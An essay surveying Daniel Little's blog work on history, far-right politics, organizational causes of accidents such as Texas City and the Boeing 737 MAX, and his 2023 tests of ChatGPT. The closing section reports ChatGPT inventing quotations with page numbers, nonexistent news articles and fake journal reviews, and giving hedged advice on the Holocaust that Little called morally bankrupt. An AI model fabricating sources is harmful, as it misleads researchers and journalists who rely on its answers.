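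Little can publish a blog post without anyone else's approval. In *New thinking about generational change about race*, Little (2026) discusses a survey analysis by the political scientists Christopher DeSante and Candis Watts Smith. He writes that white millennials have, on average, the same level of racist attitudes as older whites. But in the figures he gives, 59 percent of the millennials agreed that whites have advantages because of their skin color, compared with 43 percent of the older group. Little mentions this difference and repeats the researchers' judgment that the differences are small. A referee would probably have asked him to explain why a difference of 16 percentage points counts as small.

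Readers sometimes correct Little's posts after they appear. When he complained that a book on suburban history did not even try to explain how suburbs shape social life, the editor of Points replied that some of its contributors had begun to do so. Such corrections depend on who happens to be reading. Manzo and the other critics who replied to Little's 2012 essay in *Sociologica* examined it more thoroughly.

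Carrigan's *The intellectual legitimacy of academic blogging* (2014) quotes Little's view that blogging is "an entirely legitimate primary way of contributing to philosophy and sociology". Little doubts that posts are only working notes and that articles are the authoritative version. The case for this view is good when he proposes a concept or a question, but weaker when a conclusion depends on data.

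### The philosophy of history

Some posts grew into books. In *Ten years of Understanding Society* (2017), Little wrote that he had developed *New Directions in the Philosophy of Social Science* entirely through the blog. His work on history began before the blog. His entry "Philosophy of History" first appeared in the online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in February 2007. It covers the older search for a direction or meaning in history, such as Hegel's, and later philosophers' questions about how historians know and explain the past.

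In 2008 Little described an undergraduate seminar in which he had assigned Robert Darnton's reviews of books on the French Revolution. Darnton, a historian of France, had written them over about twenty years. Albert Soboul explained the revolution through social classes, Richard Cobb emphasized people's shared outlooks, and Simon Schama told the story through individuals. Little concluded that historians never know an event with finality. He also found a philosophy of history in Darnton's comments on these historians, including the view that events could have gone differently.

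*New Contributions to the Philosophy of History* (2010) develops this approach. Little argues that philosophers should study the problems historians face in their work, such as what makes something a cause, or whether "the French Revolution" names a single thing. He thinks large events are contingent because people make history within institutions and circumstances they inherit, but that historians can still explain these events by tracing mechanisms. His cases include the French and Chinese revolutions, the spread of railroads, and farming in China. But good historians disagree about method, as Darnton's reviews show, so a philosopher who learns from their practice still needs an independent reason to prefer one method to another.

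*Confronting Evil in History* (2022) also has roots in an honors class Little taught on Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a pastor whom the Nazis executed. The class led him to read more about the Holocaust. He then wrote posts on it, the Soviet labor camps and the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. He was particularly moved by Vasily Grossman, a Soviet writer who reported on the Holocaust and wrote fiction about it and about Stalinism.

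In the book, Little argues that historians can investigate such atrocities because human beings and their institutions carried them out, and should not treat them as incomprehensible exceptions to normal history. He thinks historians owe the victims a truthful account and should try to understand the experience of both victims and perpetrators. He also hopes that facing this history honestly can make societies more resistant to cruelty. That is harder to support, since the Holocaust was already widely known by the time of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

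### The far right and American democracy

Little began a long series on the politics of hate in 2016, in response to the racism, misogyny and religious bigotry he saw in that year's presidential campaign. As in his philosophy of social science, he was interested in individuals, and he thought that people probably could not understand far-right extremism without understanding far-right extremists.

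*Making a far-right activist*, from Understanding Society (2025), is about the anthropologist Agnieszka Pasieka, who spent years among young far-right activists in Europe. Her study of three young Italians attributes the movement's appeal to a supportive community, a sense of injustice, and talk of sacrifice and heroism. Little objects that this makes them sound like idealists tired of ordinary politics. Pasieka records the racism of these groups but leaves racial hatred out of her closing explanation. Little contrasts her with Kathleen Blee and Cynthia Miller-Idriss, who treat racism as central to the American far right. But by Little's own methodological localism, Italian and American activists may simply differ. He notes that Miller-Idriss reviewed Pasieka's book favorably.

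His posts on American politics are more openly partisan. In *How democracies die* (Understanding Society, 2026), he discusses a comparison by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt between the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 and a far-right assault on the French parliament in 1934. France's main conservative party tolerated the groups involved. Little thinks Republicans have likewise "entirely failed to denounce efforts to bypass or destroy our democratic institutions".

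Levitsky and Ziblatt use the term "semi-loyal democrats" for politicians who profess support for democracy but cooperate with extremists. Loyal democrats expel extremists from their party, cut ties with antidemocratic groups, clearly condemn political violence, and join with rival parties to defeat extremists. Little finds very few loyal democrats among elected Republicans in Congress. He says that John McCain and Liz Cheney meet the standard, though neither was still in Congress when he wrote, and that Mitch McConnell does not. He doesn't go through the four tests for each person. McConnell is a mixed case, since he condemned the January 6 attack on the Capitol and held Donald Trump responsible for it, but voted to acquit him at the impeachment trial.

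Another post from January 2026 discusses *The Dual State* (1941) by Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish lawyer who had worked in Nazi Germany. Fraenkel described a state in which ordinary law still governed contracts and property, but the regime could override it whenever it chose. Little felt "a harrowing sense of familiarity" reading this, and compared it with Trump's rule by executive order and the growth of immigration enforcement. He asked whether the Department of Homeland Security had become the administration's Gestapo. The comparison is weakest on the courts. A Prussian court had ruled that nobody could appeal the necessity of police measures under Hitler's emergency decree, whereas American federal courts blocked many of Trump's orders in 2025.

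Little's remedies are mostly educational and local. He draws on the philosopher Stephen Esquith, who has worked on peacebuilding in Mali, for the idea that education can teach people to respect each other as equal citizens. Little thinks this would also weaken racism. For universities facing anonymous hate messages, he recommends building friendships and organizations across groups before a crisis, having leaders speak up for inclusion, preparing people for occasional incidents, and protecting everyone from violence.

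In November 2025, Little's Understanding Society post *Affirming Democracy* invited readers to a group blog, also called *Affirming Democracy*, which he edits with Gary Krenz. Its contributors describe themselves as "a small group of friends and neighbors" who reject the federal government's turn to "authoritarianism, racism, and lawlessness". They support "a just and equal multicultural democracy, governed by law and constitution". They condemn the administration's treatment of immigrants, its cuts to Medicaid, its attacks on universities and medical research, and its abandonment of Ukraine. They say they have no shared credo and encourage readers to find their own ways of supporting peaceful protest.

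## Technological accidents, organizations and AI

When Little stepped down as chancellor in the summer of 2018, he was looking for a new subject. By September he was studying how organizations contribute to large accidents, such as the 1984 Bhopal gas leak in India, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. His research led to a book about government agencies. It also made him cautious about automated systems several years before he tried ChatGPT.

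### A philosopher among engineers

In *Philosophy and the study of technology failure* (2018), a post on his blog, Little argues that philosophers can add to what engineers, organizational specialists and policy experts contribute to the subject. Accidents have several kinds of causes, and someone from outside these fields may find it easier to see how the causes fit together. Though complicated, accidents are easier for an outsider to understand than quantum mechanics, so a philosopher can learn enough to judge how much each kind of cause mattered. Similarly, philosophers of biology rarely make biological discoveries, but they help biologists work out what their theories imply. Philosophers also have long practice with questions of fault, which arise because accidents hurt people and sometimes result from culpable behavior.

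Little already expected to find that organizational flaws are a common and often unrecognized cause of accidents, and he compared this to a paradigm shift. But five days earlier he had credited several researchers, including the sociologists Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan and Andrew Hopkins, with showing how much an accident's organizational background matters. Specialists therefore knew the idea well, and Little mostly sorted and connected their findings.

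### Four kinds of causes

In *Sources of technology failure* (2023), Little divides the causes of accidents into four groups. He thinks major disasters often involve most or all of them.

| Kind of cause | What goes wrong | Little's examples |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Parts affect each other in unexpected ways, or a design or instrument is flawed | Texas City refinery |
| Organizational dysfunctions | Managers cut costs too far, units communicate poorly, or training is weak | Deepwater Horizon |
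| Behavioral shortcomings | People take shortcuts, get distracted or hide mistakes | Bhopal, Texas City refinery |
| Regulatory shortcomings | Agencies lack money or powers, or serve the industry they oversee | Longford gas plant in Australia, Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio |

An organizational dysfunction is a persistent feature of how an organization works that makes it fail at its task. Daniel Little distinguishes it from a system failure because the two call for different remedies. In a nuclear plant, for example, a chain reaction can start by accident if workers bring too much radioactive solution together. Managers can train and supervise the workers better, or engineers can design containers that nobody can bring close enough together to start one.

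The 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which killed 15 people, shows how the four groups work in practice. Little's account draws on the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. A tall tower at the refinery held flammable liquid that was supposed to stay below ten feet. The level instrument measured only up to that height and above it gave only an alarm, a system failure that left the operators with no way of knowing that the liquid had risen to 80 feet. The liquid then reached the top of the tower, overflowed, caught fire and exploded.

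Little adds that workers routinely ignored the alarm. If workers on every shift ignore an alarm, their managers have probably tolerated it, so this apparent behavioral shortcoming also has an organizational cause. In another post from 2023, Little does list Texas City among the accidents in which investigators can find persistent organizational features such as cost cutting and a weak safety culture. He also observes that executives often measure safety by workdays lost to injuries. A refinery could do well on that measure while its operators were overfilling a tower.

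Little doesn't identify a regulatory cause at Texas City. He says the Chemical Safety Board lacks adequate enforcement tools, but the more important question is whether any inspector had checked the level instrument or noticed the ignored alarm before the explosion. The classification is useful because it prompts an investigator to ask that question. It doesn't show how much each cause contributed, although Little said in 2018 that a philosopher could help with this.

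### The Boeing 737 MAX

Little's fullest example of regulatory failure is the Boeing 737 MAX. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) reports that one crashed off Indonesia in late 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed a few months later after leaving Ethiopia for Nairobi, killing 157. Governments around the world then grounded the roughly 400 in service.

Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing airframe and repositioned them, which changed how the aircraft flew. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply and might stall, so one faulty reading could set it off. In *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters* (2019), written before the investigations ended, Little cites suspicions that the pilots had about 40 seconds to recover control.

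The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the safety evaluation to Boeing's own employees. Delegation saves the agency money and uses the company's expertise. But the employees' careers depended on Boeing, which wanted to bring out new planes quickly to compete with Airbus. Little calls this an inherent conflict of interest.

In *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), Little discusses a New York Times investigation that found the FAA never fully analyzed Boeing's MCAS software. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS more aggressive but did not submit the change in a safety assessment. The FAA was therefore relying on Boeing's assurances about a system that Boeing had since altered.

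Little blamed Boeing as well as the regulator. In *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), which he described as a preliminary sketch based on public sources, he concluded that Boeing's management had put cost and speed ahead of its engineers' judgment. He also thought Boeing gave pilots too little training and information to override the software when necessary.

The aircraft industry also lobbied successfully for a 2018 law that extended delegation. The law did not cause the crashes, since the FAA had certified the MAX under the older rules. Little saw the law as evidence of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to oversee it. He concluded that delegation had gone too far, but did not settle what should replace it. An agency that did all the work itself would need much more money and many more experts.

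Delegation is common outside aviation too. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* gives the example of slaughterhouse employees taking over parts of hog inspection from government workers. Flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. Little's list of causes includes the more specific problem that the FAA no longer had enough expertise of its own to detect a design failure.

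### Whether anyone can run such systems safely

Perrow doubted that better management could make every technology safe. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, of which he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators". He blamed two properties of such systems, complexity and tight coupling. Complexity produces interactions that operators don't expect, and tight coupling lets one failure spread to other parts before operators can diagnose it. Little gives the example of a pump that fails in a reactor's cooling loop while a valve is stuck. In less than a minute the fuel rods are hot enough to boil away the water. In systems with both properties, a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever safety measures people take, according to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of Perrow's theory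 by AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studies the same difficulties but is more confident that engineers and managers can deal with them. In *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, Little adopts her idea that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who manage it. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Designers start with a rule, such as never having the power on while an access door is open. They then work out what enforces it at each level, from the switch on the door to the company's managers and the regulator. After an accident, investigators ask why those controls failed. Leveson thought the maintenance worker involved at Bhopal played only a minor part in the accident. She pointed to gauges out of service, deficient alarms, a poor response to earlier safety audits, a shortage of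 oxygen masks and cost cutting.

Little values Hopkins mainly for his detailed case studies, especially *Lessons from Longford*, about the 1998 explosion at an Esso gas plant in Australia. One lesson is that old plants grow by additions over many years until nobody understands the whole. Little also finds Hopkins persuasive on "safety case" regulation, which requires a company to show how it will control the hazards of an entire operation. He suggests that executives in risky industries read four to six such case studies, and thinks this would make them much better prepared to prevent disasters. The reading would help executives who don't understand the risks, but it would do less about the production pressures and divided incentives that Little found at Boeing.

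Vaughan wrote the best-known study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. She argued that NASA and its contractor had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, as normal. In November 2019, Little wrote on Understanding Society that a memoir by Allan McDonald, a manager at the contractor, had changed his understanding somewhat. McDonald described engineers who had precise, well-founded worries and recommended against launching. The coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, had produced the worst damage, and the forecast for Challenger was 22 to 26 degrees. If McDonald is right, the engineers still saw the danger, and the main failure was that managers at NASA and the contractor did not give their warning enough weight.

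Other researchers began by studying organizations that rarely fail. One of them recalls in *Organizing for Reliability* that these organizations ran risky operations under time pressure, yet were "nearly error free" in the best cases. Little's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that researchers found in such organizations: leaders put safety first, several independent channels carry important information, people close to a danger have the authority to act, and everyone learns from near misses.

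The organizational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such findings into advice for managers, such as paying attention to weak signals of trouble and deferring to expertise. Little uses the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia to illustrate the danger of oversimplifying. NASA managers dismissed evidence that foam had struck the shuttle during liftoff because they grouped the strike with many earlier debris strikes. Little thinks Weick and Sutcliffe should have given more attention to the priorities of top management and to the value of a safety executive who doesn't answer to the managers responsible for production.

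Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe Perrow's theory and the high-reliability research as the two prominent sociological schools on organizational aspects of safety. Leveson finds Perrow's theory too pessimistic and the high-reliability research too simple. Little leaves open whether the high-reliability organization is "more chimera than reality", but he thinks better organizations would make disasters less frequent.

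That view is partly compatible with Perrow's, since good management could make accidents rarer even if it can't prevent them all. The disagreement matters most for technologies where a single accident would be intolerable. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power, and Little's case for reform doesn't refute him. The successful organizations don't refute him either, because researchers chose them for their good records, and an organization can go many years without an accident that its system makes possible.

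### Failing agencies and emergent organizations

*A New Social Ontology of Government* (2020) applies Little's interest in dysfunction to government. Social ontology is the study of what kinds of things social entities such as governments and organizations are. Little asks why agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission so often do their jobs poorly. He attributes much of the problem to the people and groups inside them. Leaders cannot fully control their staff, working groups have conflicting priorities, and some officials manipulate information to gain an advantage.

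Outsiders can also capture an agency's decisions. Little later compared his list on Understanding Society with a study of Soviet economic agencies by Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich. They found many of the same problems under Stalin, who, even as a dictator, could not make a large organization work simply by giving orders.

Perrow was as pessimistic about regulators as he was about reactors, but for different reasons. Little explains in *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) that Perrow blamed regulatory failures mainly on powerful interests, and only in small part on complexity and tight coupling. Little suggests that tighter coupling might even help an agency if it connected scientists and inspectors more directly with the commissioners who make decisions.

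Little then looks for groups that could counter an industry's influence. The general public soon loses interest in most safety issues, but public interest organizations and investigative reporters can keep up pressure for longer. He predicted that press coverage of the 737 MAX would almost certainly lead to improvements. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring more FAA scrutiny. Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals now take longer than ever, partly because of that law. Two fatal crashes had also put pressure on Congress, so it is hard to know how much the press contributed.

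The 2020 book explained failure mainly through the actions of individuals and groups, much as Little's principle of microfoundations would suggest. In *Are organizations emergent?* (2023), he asks whether organizations also have stable properties of their own. He imagines two similar chemical plants, Alpha and Beta. Alpha has occasional fires and small explosions, weak training and a long history of cost cutting. Beta's supervisors believe that executives would want them to stop production to check an odd temperature reading, but Alpha's supervisors don't. Workers come and go for decades, but newcomers learn the habits of their plant, and Alpha keeps having more accidents even though nobody there wants them.

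Little concludes that such properties are "emergent in some moderate sense". The example shows that a safety culture need not depend on any particular person, though it still depends on supervisors and trainers to pass it on. Little accepts that people can change it. A reader objected that the parent company's priorities lie outside the plant and so are not a property of it.

The two plants are imaginary, but Little's wider argument also needs this kind of comparison, because most of his real cases are disasters. If investigators find cost cutting at every plant that exploded, they still have to check how common it is at plants that did not explode.

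### Automation and ChatGPT

Little's first warnings about automation concerned ordinary software. In a 2019 post about electronic health records, he drew on Leveson's point that automation moves people into maintenance and supervision, where their mistakes can be very serious, rather than removing them from the system. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that worked thousands of times before a small software flaw caused it to start giving patients excessive doses in 1985. Little supported electronic records, but he warned that automated systems can contain wrong assumptions and present information so confusingly that doctors make mistakes.

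Little was skeptical of ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, before he tried it. After an evening with it in January 2023, he wrote on Understanding Society that he was "frankly amazed" at how coherent and informative its answers were. He suggested thinking of it as a "large-scale knowledge aggregator". However, its answers gave no sources and did not compare the merits of different scholarly interpretations.

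Little questioned ChatGPT about *Neighbors*, Jan Gross's book on the 1941 massacre of Jews by their Polish neighbors in Jedwabne. It first put the number of victims at over 300, then gave a range of 300 to 1,600 when Little challenged it. It also cited three news articles that apparently did not exist. Its advice to avoid broad generalizations about the Holocaust troubled him most, and he called that advice "morally bankrupt". He did not want AI to make people's ethical judgments for them, but he also did not want histories that treat good and evil neutrally. He wondered whether this conflict was the deep question in AI ethics, but did not resolve it.

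The next day he published *Ten paper topics in philosophy and history framed by ChatGPT* (2023), a test of ChatGPT's answers on ten possible essay topics. Most of the answers were surprisingly good. One was completely wrong, describing the philosopher Brian Epstein as a cognitive scientist and his book *The Ant Trap* as a study of intelligence and the brain. None would have passed as a university paper, but Little thought a student could use them to do 10 to 20 hours of work in two. ChatGPT also accurately summarized his own *Confronting Evil in History*, and he supposed it must have analyzed the book's text.

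His view hardened in March. Little (2023), in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, points out that the book appeared in October 2022, after the model's training texts ended in 2021. When he asked for quotations from the book, ChatGPT invented five with page numbers, including one from page 97, although the book has only 68 pages. When he then asked for reviews of *A New Social Ontology of Government*, it invented three and attributed them to real journals and well-respected scholars who would have been suitable reviewers.

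Little concluded that there is no evidence or reasoning behind ChatGPT's text. He thought that the program only chooses words that often follow the preceding ones, and that language models were therefore still very far from general artificial intelligence. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan had similarly warned against using words such as "knows" and "believes" in ways that make these systems seem more human than they are.

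The invented quotations show that ChatGPT could produce convincing details that had no basis, but not that it never reasoned. LSE's *Introduction to Generative AI for researchers* argues that a model must form some internal model of the human world to predict text well, which would help explain the good answers Little received in January. ChatGPT may have summarized his book accurately simply because its training texts included his ideas, since he had blogged about some of the book's subjects for years.

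Little's description also leaves out an important part of ChatGPT's training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. This further training may have produced the cautious, even-handed remarks about the Holocaust.

Little's verdict applies to a chatbot of early 2023. Language models can now search the web, cite the pages they find and work through long problems before answering. By 2026 they had proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, so it is no longer true that no reasoning lies behind their text. Little worried about a journalist who asks a chatbot for Vladimir Putin's statements on Russian nationalism and prints them. Language models still sometimes invent sources, so that journalist would still need to check every quotation.
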